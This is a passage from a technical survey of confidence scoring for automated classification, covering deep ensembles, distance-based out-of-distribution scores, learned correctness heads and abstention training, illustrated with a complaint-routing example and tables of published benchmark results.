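Mutual information is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the right model parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. The table gives the values in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.

| Score | All five at 0.7 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.5, 0.03 |
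|---|---|---|
| Probability of the averaged prediction | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Mean entropy | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.41 |

With a threshold of 0.90, both complaints go to a clerk, but they call for different remedies. All five networks split the probability for the first complaint between the two departments, which suggests data uncertainty, so the clerk may need the order record to decide. For the second, three networks assign a high probability to one department and a fourth assigns a high probability to another. This suggests model uncertainty, perhaps because the complaint is about a new product, so the clerk's answer is worth adding to the training data.

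Mutual information is a poor confidence score on its own. If all five networks gave billing a probability of 0.5, the mutual information would be zero because they agree, even though the averaged probability would be only 0.5. The averaged probability of the predicted class is a more sensible starting point for deciding whether to automate, because it estimates the chance that the prediction is right.

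Averaging logits can hide disagreement between the networks, so a system that relies on that disagreement should also average probabilities instead. In the second complaint, averaging the logits gives billing a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.70, because a network at 0.99 has an extreme logit and outweighs the less confident ones. The first complaint stays at 0.70 either way. *Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Njieutcheu Tassi, 2024) compared the two kinds of averaging on four image datasets for ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and combinations of them. Averaging logits reduced the calibration error but made it harder to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. An operator who picks the variant with the lowest ECE may therefore automate fewer cases.

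### Why averaging changes the order

Unlike recalibration with an increasing function, an ensemble can reverse the order of two cases, because the other networks add information. Suppose the first of five networks gives its predicted department a score of 0.97 for complaint A and 0.95 for complaint B. The other four give the same departments 0.55, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.88 for A, and 0.94, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.97 for B. The averages are 0.74 and 0.95, so B now ranks above A.

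*Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (Ding, Cao and Luo, 2023) explains why such changes help most at the top of the ranking. An average score can be close to 1 only if every member's score is close to 1. Five networks, for example, can average 0.99 only if each gives at least 0.95. A single network may be confidently wrong on a difficult case, but five separately trained ones are less likely to be confident about the same wrong class. Averaging therefore removes difficult cases from the top of the ranking and leaves the easy ones, on which all the networks are confident. The paper also proves, under some assumptions, that an ensemble has a lower error rate on accepted cases than a single member does, at least when the automated share is small enough.

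Ding and colleagues got the idea for the proof from an experiment, on three image and three text datasets, that examined where the ensemble's benefit comes from. They split each test set in half by how much the five networks' probabilities differed. Using the ensemble only on the half with more disagreement, and a single network on the rest, gave almost the same risk-coverage curve as using the ensemble on every example. Using the ensemble only on the half with less disagreement was hardly better than using a single network throughout.

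### More accuracy or a better ranking

An ensemble can raise the automated share in two ways. It may predict the right class more often, which raises the maximum share that can be automated, or it may rank its errors better, which brings the system closer to that maximum. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the accuracy gain from combining five networks on ImageNet. With a perfect ranking and a 2% limit on errors among automated predictions, that gain would raise the maximum from 79.4% to 82.5%. Any larger increase in the automated share would have to come from better ranking.

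Ding and colleagues found that an ensemble of five networks had a lower AURC than one network on all six datasets. The reduction ranged from about 10% on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to about 23% on CIFAR-10. AURC reflects both accuracy and how well a model ranks its errors, but another of their experiments helps to separate the two. On CIFAR-10, they compared an ensemble of four standard networks with a single network that had about four times as many parameters as a standard one. The two had similar error rates when they classified every image, but the ensemble's AURC was 0.0049, while the large network's was 0.0089, worse even than the 0.0070 of one standard network. The ensemble therefore ranked its errors better than the large network did.

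Rabanser aligned the methods so that all had the same accuracy when every case was automated. He used a ResNet-18, with ten networks in the deep ensemble, and reported accuracy at automated shares from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The next table uses those results to show the largest of these shares that stays within a 2% error budget. Food101 contains photographs of dishes, and StanfordCars contains photographs of cars. The last column is the ceiling for a perfect ranking at the same overall accuracy.

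| Dataset | MSP | Deep ensemble | Checkpoints | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 76.6% |
| Food101 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 82.8% |
| StanfordCars | 20% | 30% | 30% | 79.2% |

On three of the four datasets, a better ranking alone increased the share that could be automated by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points; the figures are approximate because the shares were tested in coarse steps. CIFAR-10 showed no gain with an error limit of 2%. With a limit of 1%, both alternatives could automate 70% of the images, while the MSP exceeded the limit at all ten shares because some errors had very high scores. The checkpoints did as well as the ensemble here with a single training run. Applying the checkpoint method to each member of the ensemble raised accuracy slightly at most shares but didn't change any of the figures in the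 table.

All the alternatives allowed far less automation than a perfect ranking would. There is a similar gap in the text results of Ding and colleagues. Their ensemble was right 85% of the time on MNLI, so a perfect ranking would allow about 87% automation with a 2% error budget, but the ensemble's ranking allowed only 20%.

A larger test, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), was less favourable. It compared 18 methods on ImageNet, and most had an error AUROC within 0.014 of a single ordinary network's. Only methods outside the ensemble family clearly improved on that network, and those had lower accuracy. The choice of dataset may explain part of the difference from the smaller tests, since on nine of the thirteen tasks the order of the methods on CIFAR-10 was a poor guide to their order on ImageNet. Another possible reason is that the study started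 from an already trained ResNet-50, which may leave the members of an ensemble more alike than training from scratch does.

An operator can use a calibration set to measure separately how much an ensemble gains from better ranking of predictions and from better accuracy. To measure the gain from ranking alone, the operator keeps the single network's predicted class and uses the ensemble's average probability for that class as the score. Letting the ensemble choose the class as well adds the gain from accuracy.

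### Running the full ensemble on fewer cases

If most of the benefit comes from half of the cases, running five networks on all of them is wasteful. But nobody knows which cases the networks disagree on until they have run. A cascade therefore uses the first network's score to estimate where the others could change the result, and runs them only on those cases.

The usual cascade runs more networks only when the first network's confidence is below a threshold. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) shows that this is an efficient way to save computation if the aim is higher accuracy, but not if the aim is to decide which cases to accept. Suppose the system accepts a complaint when the average probability that five networks give to a department is at least 0.90. If the first network's highest probability is 0.45, the average can't reach 0.90 for any department,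 even if the other four networks are certain. Running them might correct the predicted department, but a clerk will read the complaint anyway.

The paper's cascade runs the remaining networks only when the first network's score falls in a window around the acceptance threshold, where they are most likely to change the decision. In tests with two EfficientNet-B2 networks, widening the window efficiently increased the share automated at a 5% error rate. If 20% of complaints fall in the window of a five-network cascade, each complaint takes an average of 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 passes instead of five.

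The upper edge of the window needs more care than the lower one. A first score of 0.99 doesn't guarantee acceptance, because the average falls below 0.90 if the other four networks average less than 0.88. In the earlier example with disagreement, three of the five networks gave billing 0.99. If one of those runs first and the window ends at 0.97, the system automates the complaint without running the network that gave billing 0.03. An ensemble is best at lowering the scores of confident errors of this kind, so an operator with a strict budget should check on labelled cases how many of them a given window lets through.

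### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

Using different remedies for the two problems assumes that mean entropy measures data uncertainty and mutual information measures model uncertainty. Researchers disagree about how far this assumption holds outside worked examples.

Mucsányi and colleagues computed both quantities on ImageNet for twelve methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Images that scored high on one tended to score high on the other, which suggests that the two measure much the same thing. The rank correlation between them ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

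Some of the correlation between mean entropy and mutual information is real, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the networks have seen too few of them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement among human annotators with the model uncertainty from a related formula. They found correlations of at most 0.45 and attributed any correlation above that to the formulas. Images that, like the second complaint, have high mutual information and low mean entropy are therefore uncommon in practice.

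*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that uncertainty cannot be split exactly into data uncertainty and model uncertainty. It cites evidence that estimates of data uncertainty detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of model uncertainty do, and that estimates of model uncertainty predict disagreement among annotators just as well as estimates of data uncertainty do.

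Other objections concern the formula for mutual information. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises a 2023 analysis by Wimmer and colleagues, which found that mutual information lacks several properties one might expect of a measure of model uncertainty. One is that the same spread should give the same value. Two networks that give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020, but two that give 0.79 and 0.99 have 0.062, although both pairs are 0.2 apart. The paper instead uses the variance of the networks' probabilities, which is 0.01 for both pairs.

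*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) replies that this behaviour follows from the choice of loss. Mutual information is the measure derived from logarithmic loss, which gives more weight to a given difference in probability near 0 and 1. That seems reasonable for a system with a strict error budget, where the difference between 0.79 and 0.99 decides whether a case goes to a clerk, while cases at 0.4 and 0.6 both go to one. But the reply doesn't address the correlations, which Mucsányi and colleagues also found with a second decomposition.

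How the networks were trained seems to strongly affect how well the two uncertainties can be separated. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between them for a pretrained model but only 0.312 for one trained from scratch. It also describes a 2024 benchmark in which deep ensembles separated the two better than other methods, though no method separated them fully. Since many text classifiers start from a pretrained model, their operators should expect a high correlation until they have measured it.

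The networks in an ensemble can also disagree too little. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that ordinary training can destroy an ensemble's signal of model uncertainty even when the training objective is correct. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) examines how estimated model uncertainty can shrink while the training data still lack the relevant information. If all five networks have learned that the word "balance" means billing, they will all send a complaint about a gift card balance to billing, even if another department should handle it. Low mutual information is therefore weak evidence that the training data covered a case, though high mutual information is still a reason to review it.

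To test whether mutual information is a good way to choose complaints for labelling, an operator can train one copy of the classifier on a few hundred extra complaints with high mutual information and another on the same number chosen at random. If the first copy isn't more accurate on new complaints, high mutual information doesn't show where extra labels would be especially useful.

Mucsányi and colleagues came much closer to separating the two estimates by taking them from different methods. They paired the entropy of a single ordinary network with a score based on how far an input lies from the training data, and the correlation between the two was only 0.15.

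## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

Distance scores like the one Mucsányi and colleagues paired with entropy use the network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer, from which the logits are computed. An image classifier may have 768 features. The MSP reduces them to one number, so two inputs can have the same MSP even if their features are very different.

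### Distance to a class or to single examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input is from the nearest class. The operator runs the training data through the network and averages the features of each class c to get its centre, μ_c. The operator also computes one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how features vary around their class centres. For a new input with features f, the score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

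score = −min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales distance in each direction relative to the usual spread of the training data. Suppose training examples typically lie 3 units from their centre in one direction but only 0.5 units in another. An input that is 3 units off adds 1 to the squared distance if it is off in the first direction, and 36 if it is off in the second.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. With thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the MSP rejected 32% of the house numbers and the Mahalanobis score rejected 55%. Adding features from earlier layers and slightly adjusting each image raised the Mahalanobis score's rejection rate to 96%.

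The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features fail a statistical test of this assumption. Their method scales every feature vector to length one and scores a new input by the negative of its distance to the k-th nearest training example, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted an average of 29% of the images from five unfamiliar collections, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis score and 58% for the MSP. The Mahalanobis results also varied widely between collections, from 6% of the images accepted in one to 84% in another.

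### The Trust Score

Neither of these distances depends on which class the classifier predicted. The Trust Score, from Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, does. It begins by removing outliers from each class. For every training example, the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class (k = 10 in the paper) and drops the fraction α of examples for which this distance is largest. For a new input x, it then computes

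Trust Score = (distance from x to the nearest other class) / (distance from x to the predicted class)

where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest remaining example. A score below 1 means that some other class is closer than the predicted one.

Suppose a complaint classifier uses two features. The remaining billing examples are at (8, 1), (9, 2) and (8, 3), and the delivery examples are at (2, 7), (1, 8) and (2, 9). The classifier predicts billing for two new complaints, A at (8, 2) and B at (4, 6).

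| | Complaint A | Complaint B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest billing example | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Distance to nearest delivery example | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Trust Score | 7.8 | 0.45 |

B's low score indicates that the complaint probably belongs to delivery. If a clerk had mistakenly filed a delivery complaint at (4, 7) under billing, B would be only 1.0 from a "billing" example and, without outlier removal, would score 2.2. The method would remove that example because it is 5.7 from its nearest billing neighbour, while the others are 1.4 from theirs.

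Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high Trust Score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier and a low one means it disagrees. This doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because even the best possible classifier gets ambiguous complaints wrong. In their experiments, the Trust Score ranked predictions better than the classifier's own confidence on five small datasets with few features. It helped little or not at all on images, and the result on CIFAR-100 was essentially negative. The advantage also shrank as they trained a classifier to higher accuracy.

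### Unfamiliar inputs and familiar errors

Detecting a kind of input the model was never trained on is a different task from detecting an error on a familiar input. Suppose the complaint classifier receives a job application with features at (30, 25). The application is 31 units from the nearest training example of any class, while A is 1.0 away and B is 2.2. A limit of 10 on this distance stops the job application but lets B through. The Trust Score has the opposite weakness. The job application is about equally far from both classes, so it scores 1.04 and ranks above B.

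A distance score can detect every unfamiliar input and still leave a company unable to automate anything. In the earlier example, 840 of the 1,000 complaints are clear and 160 are ambiguous, and the classifier gets half of the ambiguous ones right. If 50 job applications are added, a distance score might rank all 50 below every complaint but be unrelated to whether a complaint is ambiguous. It would then rank the complaints no better than a random number would, so with an error budget of 2% the company could automate nothing.

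Now suppose the MSP ranks all the clear complaints above the ambiguous ones but also gives a high score to 10 of the job applications. The company can automate 864 cases (the 840 clear complaints, the 10 job applications and 14 ambiguous complaints), with about 17 expected errors. The MSP is worse than the distance score at detecting unfamiliar inputs but far more useful. Using the distance score to remove the job applications and the MSP to rank the rest would let the company automate 875 cases.

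The ambiguous complaints can be close to the training data because it contains many like them, while a clear billing complaint in unusual language may be far from it. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) concludes from its experiments that the Mahalanobis score does not depend on the classifier's confidence in its prediction. This helps with unfamiliar inputs that get a high MSP, but it means the score ignores that confidence, which is the best available evidence about errors on familiar inputs. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), recent studies show that methods optimised to detect unfamiliar inputs are generally worse at detecting errors.

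Distance measures can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two had similar features. The researchers also found that keeping only the most relevant directions in the feature space improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar collection made the score worse on others, so an operator can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

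### Combining distance with the softmax

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured the conflict between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting the classifier's errors on familiar ones. They noted that the usual test for unfamiliar inputs treats every familiar input as one to accept, even if the classifier gets it wrong. A score can therefore do better on this test by ranking errors closer to correct predictions, even though an operator wants the score to separate them.

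The experiment tested a ResNet-50, trained on 200 ImageNet classes, on familiar images and on nine unfamiliar collections ranging from similar classes to random noise. The table gives two AUROCs for each score, and higher is better for both. One measures how well the score separated correct predictions from errors on familiar images, and the other how well it separated correct predictions from unfamiliar images. The residual is the part of the feature vector outside the directions in which the training data varies most, and the residual score is the negative of this part's length. ViM, an earlier method, adds the residual to the energy score.

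| Score | Correct vs wrong | Correct vs unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9041 | 0.9100 |
| Energy | 0.8205 | 0.9206 |
| Residual | 0.4759 | 0.5845 |
| ViM | 0.8062 | 0.9234 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 0.9043 | 0.9256 |

ViM gained about one percentage point over the MSP on unfamiliar images but lost ten on familiar errors. SIRC, the method that Xia and Bouganis proposed, avoided that loss. It combines a softmax score S₁, whose maximum is S_max, with a feature-based score S₂:

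C = −(S_max − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

The parameter a is set to three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ on familiar data, and b to 1 divided by that standard deviation. With the MSP as S₁, the first factor is 1 minus the MSP, and the second increases it when the features look unusual. For an input with an average S₂, the multiplier is 1.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the MSP. For an input whose S₂ is five standard deviations below the mean, the multiplier is 8.4, and an MSP of 0.95 gives the same combined score as an MSP of 0.60 on an input with an average S₂.

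SIRC's gains depended on what the unfamiliar images looked like. On random noise, its AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.893 for the MSP, but on classes similar to the familiar ones the two were almost equal. Xia and Bouganis also varied the proportion of unfamiliar images. The MSP was best when errors on familiar images caused most of the risk, but the other scores came to match or outperform it as unfamiliar images became more common.

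In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if its familiarity score and its correctness score each pass a separate threshold. They tested this on CIFAR-100 mixed with unfamiliar images, counting every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. Using nearest-neighbour distance alongside the MSP reduced the AURC from 0.368 to 0.335 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only from 0.203 to 0.197 when they were similar. The Mahalanobis score alone did much worse than the MSP alone, with AURCs of 0.465 and 0.340 respectively.

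These figures overstate the method's benefit because they use the best pair of thresholds at each automated share, chosen on the test data, so adding a second score can't make the result worse. Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they chose the thresholds on one unfamiliar collection and applied them to another. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are right against the share of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. Using both scores gave an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for the MSP alone and 24.9 for the other score alone. Choosing the best thresholds on the test data would have given 31.9, so much of the possible gain depended on knowing which unfamiliar images would arrive.

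### Confident errors and the Canary score

In an automated system, an error with a high MSP goes through without anyone noticing. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) searched the features for information missing from the MSP that would expose such errors. They varied how they measured distance, which part of the feature space they used, and whether they compared an input with all training examples or only with those of its predicted class.

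Comparing an input with its predicted class improved the distance score's error AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the MSP. The proposed explanation is that training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions that the final layer uses. An ordinary distance mostly measures those differences, so it largely repeats the information in the MSP. The useful addition came from the residual left after removing the main directions.

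Their score, Canary, works as follows:

1. Take the training examples that the classifier gets right, find the 512 directions in which their features vary most, and remove them. For a network with 768 features, this leaves a residual of 256 numbers.
2. For a new input, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among training examples of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance to s_r, the fraction of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert the MSP to a similar fraction, s_m, so that a high value of either means more confidence.
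4. Compute the score w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with the weight w chosen on familiar validation images.

Suppose w is 0.8 and an input has an s_m of 0.60. If its residual is typical, with an s_r of 0.50, the score is −0.55. If only 1% of correct validation images have a larger residual, s_r is 0.01 and the score drops to −1.33. An input with a typical residual would need an s_m of only 0.23 to get that score.

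Shin and Kim tested each of five ImageNet networks on 77 sets of images. Seventy-five sets covered 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each. The other two contained naturally difficult photographs and artistic renditions. All the images belonged to classes the networks knew, so the test measured how well errors could be found when known classes appeared in unfamiliar forms. It did not measure how well inputs outside those classes, like the job application, could be rejected. The table gives the average error AUROC for three of the networks.

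| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 0.8471 | 0.8533 | 0.8317 |
| Canary | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis score ranked errors above correct predictions more often than not. Canary's excess AURC matched or beat that of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in 382 of the 385 combinations, and its largest loss in error AUROC was 0.0002. Canary was the best of 20 scores in 308 combinations.

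The gains were consistent but mostly small. On EfficientNet-B4, excess AURC fell from 0.0875 to 0.0780, so accuracy on accepted images, averaged over all automated shares, rose by about one percentage point. On ViT-B/16, it rose by only 0.04 points. The largest gain for EfficientNet-B4, about three points, was on artistic renditions.

Canary helped most where the MSP ranked predictions worst. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. Canary raised error AUROC by 0.08 percentage points for the version whose MSP ranked predictions better, and by 0.42 for the other. An operator can therefore estimate Canary's likely benefit by measuring the MSP's error AUROC on ordinary labelled data.

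Normalising the logits, which doesn't use the features, may provide some of Canary's gain on networks with a weak MSP. Cattelan and Silva's normalisation greatly improved the ranking of another EfficientNet's predictions, but Shin and Kim did not include it in their comparison. Canary also can't detect an error if the input looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

### When distance is worth computing

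A distance score is most useful when the system will receive inputs that belong to none of its classes. Screening for them reduces automation even when none arrive. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the system sends one ordinary complaint in twenty to a clerk, regardless of its MSP. If distance is unrelated to correctness, the number of complaints the company can automate falls from 875 to about 831. If the complaints address receives a job application only once a month, screening isn't worth the lost automation unless mishandling an application would be very expensive.

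The operator also needs access to the features, which a model behind a commercial interface may not provide. Jiang and colleagues note that the Trust Score can use any representation of the data, so the operator could compute distances with a separate model that turns texts or images into vectors. These distances don't reflect what the classifier has learned, so the operator has to test whether they help.

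Finally, the operator has to keep reference data. Canary's reference set for ImageNet takes about 0.6 GB with ViT-B/16, and each lookup adds about 50 microseconds, so storage and speed are rarely obstacles. However, the operator may not be allowed to keep the data, for example if a company must delete customers' complaints after a year. The Mahalanobis score needs only the class centres and the covariance matrix. It also makes adding a class easy. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's centre and update the covariance matrix without retraining the network.

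An operator who meets these conditions can test a distance score on a mix of labelled familiar cases and real examples of misdirected or unusual inputs. The proportion of misdirected or unusual inputs should be about the same as the system will meet in use. If half the test set is job applications, the distance score will look far more useful than it would on the company's actual mail.

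## Training a model to predict its own errors or to abstain

An operator with labelled examples of right and wrong predictions can train a model to recognise the signs of an error, whereas a distance score applies a fixed formula even if the distances have little to do with errors. Another approach is to train the classifier itself to abstain.

### Learning from right and wrong predictions

The simplest method adds a small network, called a correctness head, that takes the classifier's features as input and estimates the probability that the classifier's prediction is correct. The training target is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong.

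In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed training a network, ConfidNet, to predict a more detailed target, the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. The classifier gave the complaint about the express rate 0.844 for billing, 0.114 for delivery and 0.042 for technical support. The target is therefore 0.844 if billing is correct, but 0.114 if the classifier was wrong and the correct class is delivery. The MSP is 0.844 in both cases.

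A true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the prediction is right, because no other class can have more. With K classes, a value below 1/K guarantees that it is wrong, because some other class must have more. Values in between can go either way. Nobody knows the correct class of a new case, so ConfidNet learns to predict this probability from the features by minimising

L = (1/N) Σ_i (ĉ_i − c_i)²

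where N is the number of training examples, ĉ_i is ConfidNet's output for example i and c_i is the probability that the classifier gave to that example's correct class.

The engineer trains the classifier as usual, freezes it, and trains ConfidNet's five layers on the classifier's features. They then copy the layers that produce those features and fine-tune the copy to predict confidence. The original classifier still makes every prediction, so its accuracy stays the same. The table gives the error AUROC on four image datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers).

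| Dataset | MSP | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (simple network) | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.885 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.842 | 0.863 |

ConfidNet had the highest value on every dataset, but it beat the MSP by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the risk-coverage curve improved most when 80% to 95% of cases were automated, so the method mainly helps operators who can send only a few cases to review.

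Corbière and colleagues also tried the right-or-wrong target. They compared the two targets by average precision for errors, which is high if the cases with the lowest scores are errors. On CIFAR-10, the true-class probability reached 49.9% and the right-or-wrong target 48.0%. They suggest that the true-class probability helps because errors are scarce. ConfidNet can learn from a correct prediction made with a probability of 0.55 that the case was difficult, while the right-or-wrong target is the same for every correct prediction.

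With unlimited data, the simple target should be better, because minimising its loss gives the probability that the prediction is right, whereas minimising ConfidNet's loss gives the expected true-class probability. That also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a case with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are equally likely to be classified correctly, but the first would score 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and the second 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44.

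### Too few errors to learn from

Suppose the company has 10,000 labelled complaints, trains its classifier on 9,000 and holds out the other 1,000. If the classifier is right 92% of the time on new complaints, it will make only about 80 errors on the held-out set. A large network might get 99.5% of its training complaints right, which leaves 45 errors among the 9,000. Those 45 are also unusual because the network got them wrong even after training on their labels, so many of them may be mislabelled.

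Networks are also more confident on their training data than on new cases. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) reports an MSP threshold that accepted 75% of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 64% of the test images. A correctness head that learns from the training data therefore learns from features that differ from those it receives in use.

Holding out data avoids this mismatch but leaves fewer examples to train on. Corbière and colleagues normally trained ConfidNet on the classifier's own training set, but also tried training it on a held-out tenth of the data. For the simple MNIST network, this lowered average precision for errors from 57.3% to 33.4%, because the held-out tenth contained so few errors. On CIFAR-100, average precision rose slightly, from 73.7% to 73.9%. The CIFAR-100 classifier got 95.6% of its training images right but only 66.0% of the held-out ones, so the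 5,000 held-out images contained about 1,700 errors, almost as many as the roughly 2,000 among the 45,000 training images.

Rabanser and Papernot trained a simple correctness head, a small network, to predict a ResNet-18's errors. They trained the ResNet on 80% of the data and the head on the other 20%. The head's advantage over the MSP was very small on CIFAR-10, larger on CIFAR-100 and larger still on StanfordCars. The last two datasets are harder, so they give the head more errors to learn from, and the MSP also leaves more room for improvement on them.

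They measured how much lower the head's squared error was than that of 1 minus the MSP. Better calibration lowers squared error too, so this comparison doesn't isolate improvements in ranking. But the head also beat the temperature-scaled MSP, so calibration is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Cross-validation can supply more errors. The company splits its 10,000 complaints into five parts and trains five classifiers, each on a different four parts. Each classifier classifies the part it hasn't seen, which at 92% accuracy gives about 800 errors in total. The five classifiers have different features, so the head has to use inputs that mean the same for all of them, such as the softmax probabilities or the text of the complaint.

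### Making abstention part of training

An ordinary classifier learns from every training example, including the kinds that a clerk will handle. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to studying all ten topics for an exam that requires answers on only five. A student who studies only the easiest five may do better.

Their network, SelectiveNet, has three heads on top of shared layers. The prediction head outputs class probabilities. The selection head outputs a number g between 0 and 1, which serves as the confidence score. The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training. For a batch of m examples, the loss is

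L = w [ Σ_i g_i ℓ_i / Σ_i g_i + λ max(0, c − ḡ)² ] + (1 − w) (1/m) Σ_i h_i

Here ℓ_i is the prediction head's standard −log p loss on example i, and the first term is the average of these losses weighted by the selection values. In the second term, c is the share of examples the operator wants to automate and ḡ is the average selection value. This term is zero if ḡ is at least c and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall, scaled by λ. In the last term, h_i is the auxiliary head's loss, and w sets the balance between this term and the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv used λ = 32 and w = 0.5.

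If four complaints have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.4 and all have a selection value of 1, the weighted average loss is 0.75. Reducing the fourth complaint's selection value to 0 lowers the average loss to 0.2 and ḡ to 0.75. With a target share of 75%, this incurs no penalty, so training favours leaving the complaint out. With a target of 100%, the penalty is 32 × 0.25² = 2, which exceeds the 0.55 reduction in loss, so training favours keeping it.

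The auxiliary head's loss makes the shared layers learn from every example. Without it, the network would concentrate on some examples before it had learned useful features, and might select the wrong ones.

Each target share of accepted cases needs its own training run, and the share the model actually accepts only roughly matches the target. A SelectiveNet with a target of 75% accepted 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images at the standard threshold of 0.5. The operator can correct this by choosing the threshold on new cases, which don't need labels because the operator only has to measure how many the model accepts.

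In the original CIFAR-10 test, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86% when 80% of the images were classified automatically, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with the MSP. If a 2% error rate were acceptable, SelectiveNet could automate about 88% of cases instead of 86%, based on interpolation between the tested shares.

*Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes two other methods, which give the classifier an extra output for abstaining. Both use 1 minus the probability of this output as the confidence score, and neither needs a separate model for each target share. Related methods train a model to hand a case to a particular expert.

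Deep Gamblers treats a prediction as a bet. Its loss for one example is −log(p_y + p_a / o), where p_y is the probability of the correct class, p_a is the probability of abstaining, and o is a constant between 1 and the number of classes. With o = 1.5, putting all the probability on abstaining gives a loss of log 1.5 = 0.41, whatever the correct class is. For a complaint that is equally likely to belong to billing or delivery, an even split between the two gives a loss of 0.69, so abstaining is better. A larger o increases the loss from abstaining.

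Self-adaptive training gradually replaces the labels with the network's own predictions. Its loss for one example is −[t log p_y + (1 − t) log p_a], where p_y is the probability the network gives to the labelled class, p_a is the probability it gives to abstaining, and the target t starts at 1. After each update, t moves part of the way towards p_y. If p_y stays at 0.2 and t moves a tenth of the way each time, t falls to 0.92, then 0.85, and eventually approaches 0.2. Abstaining on this example then reduces the loss more than memorising a label that may be wrong.

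### The selection head against the softmax

All three methods train a classifier and a new confidence score together, so a good result could come from either. To separate the two, Feng and colleagues ranked the predictions of the same trained model twice, once by the method's own score and once by the MSP. They computed the MSP by discarding the selection head or the abstention output and taking the softmax over the real classes only.

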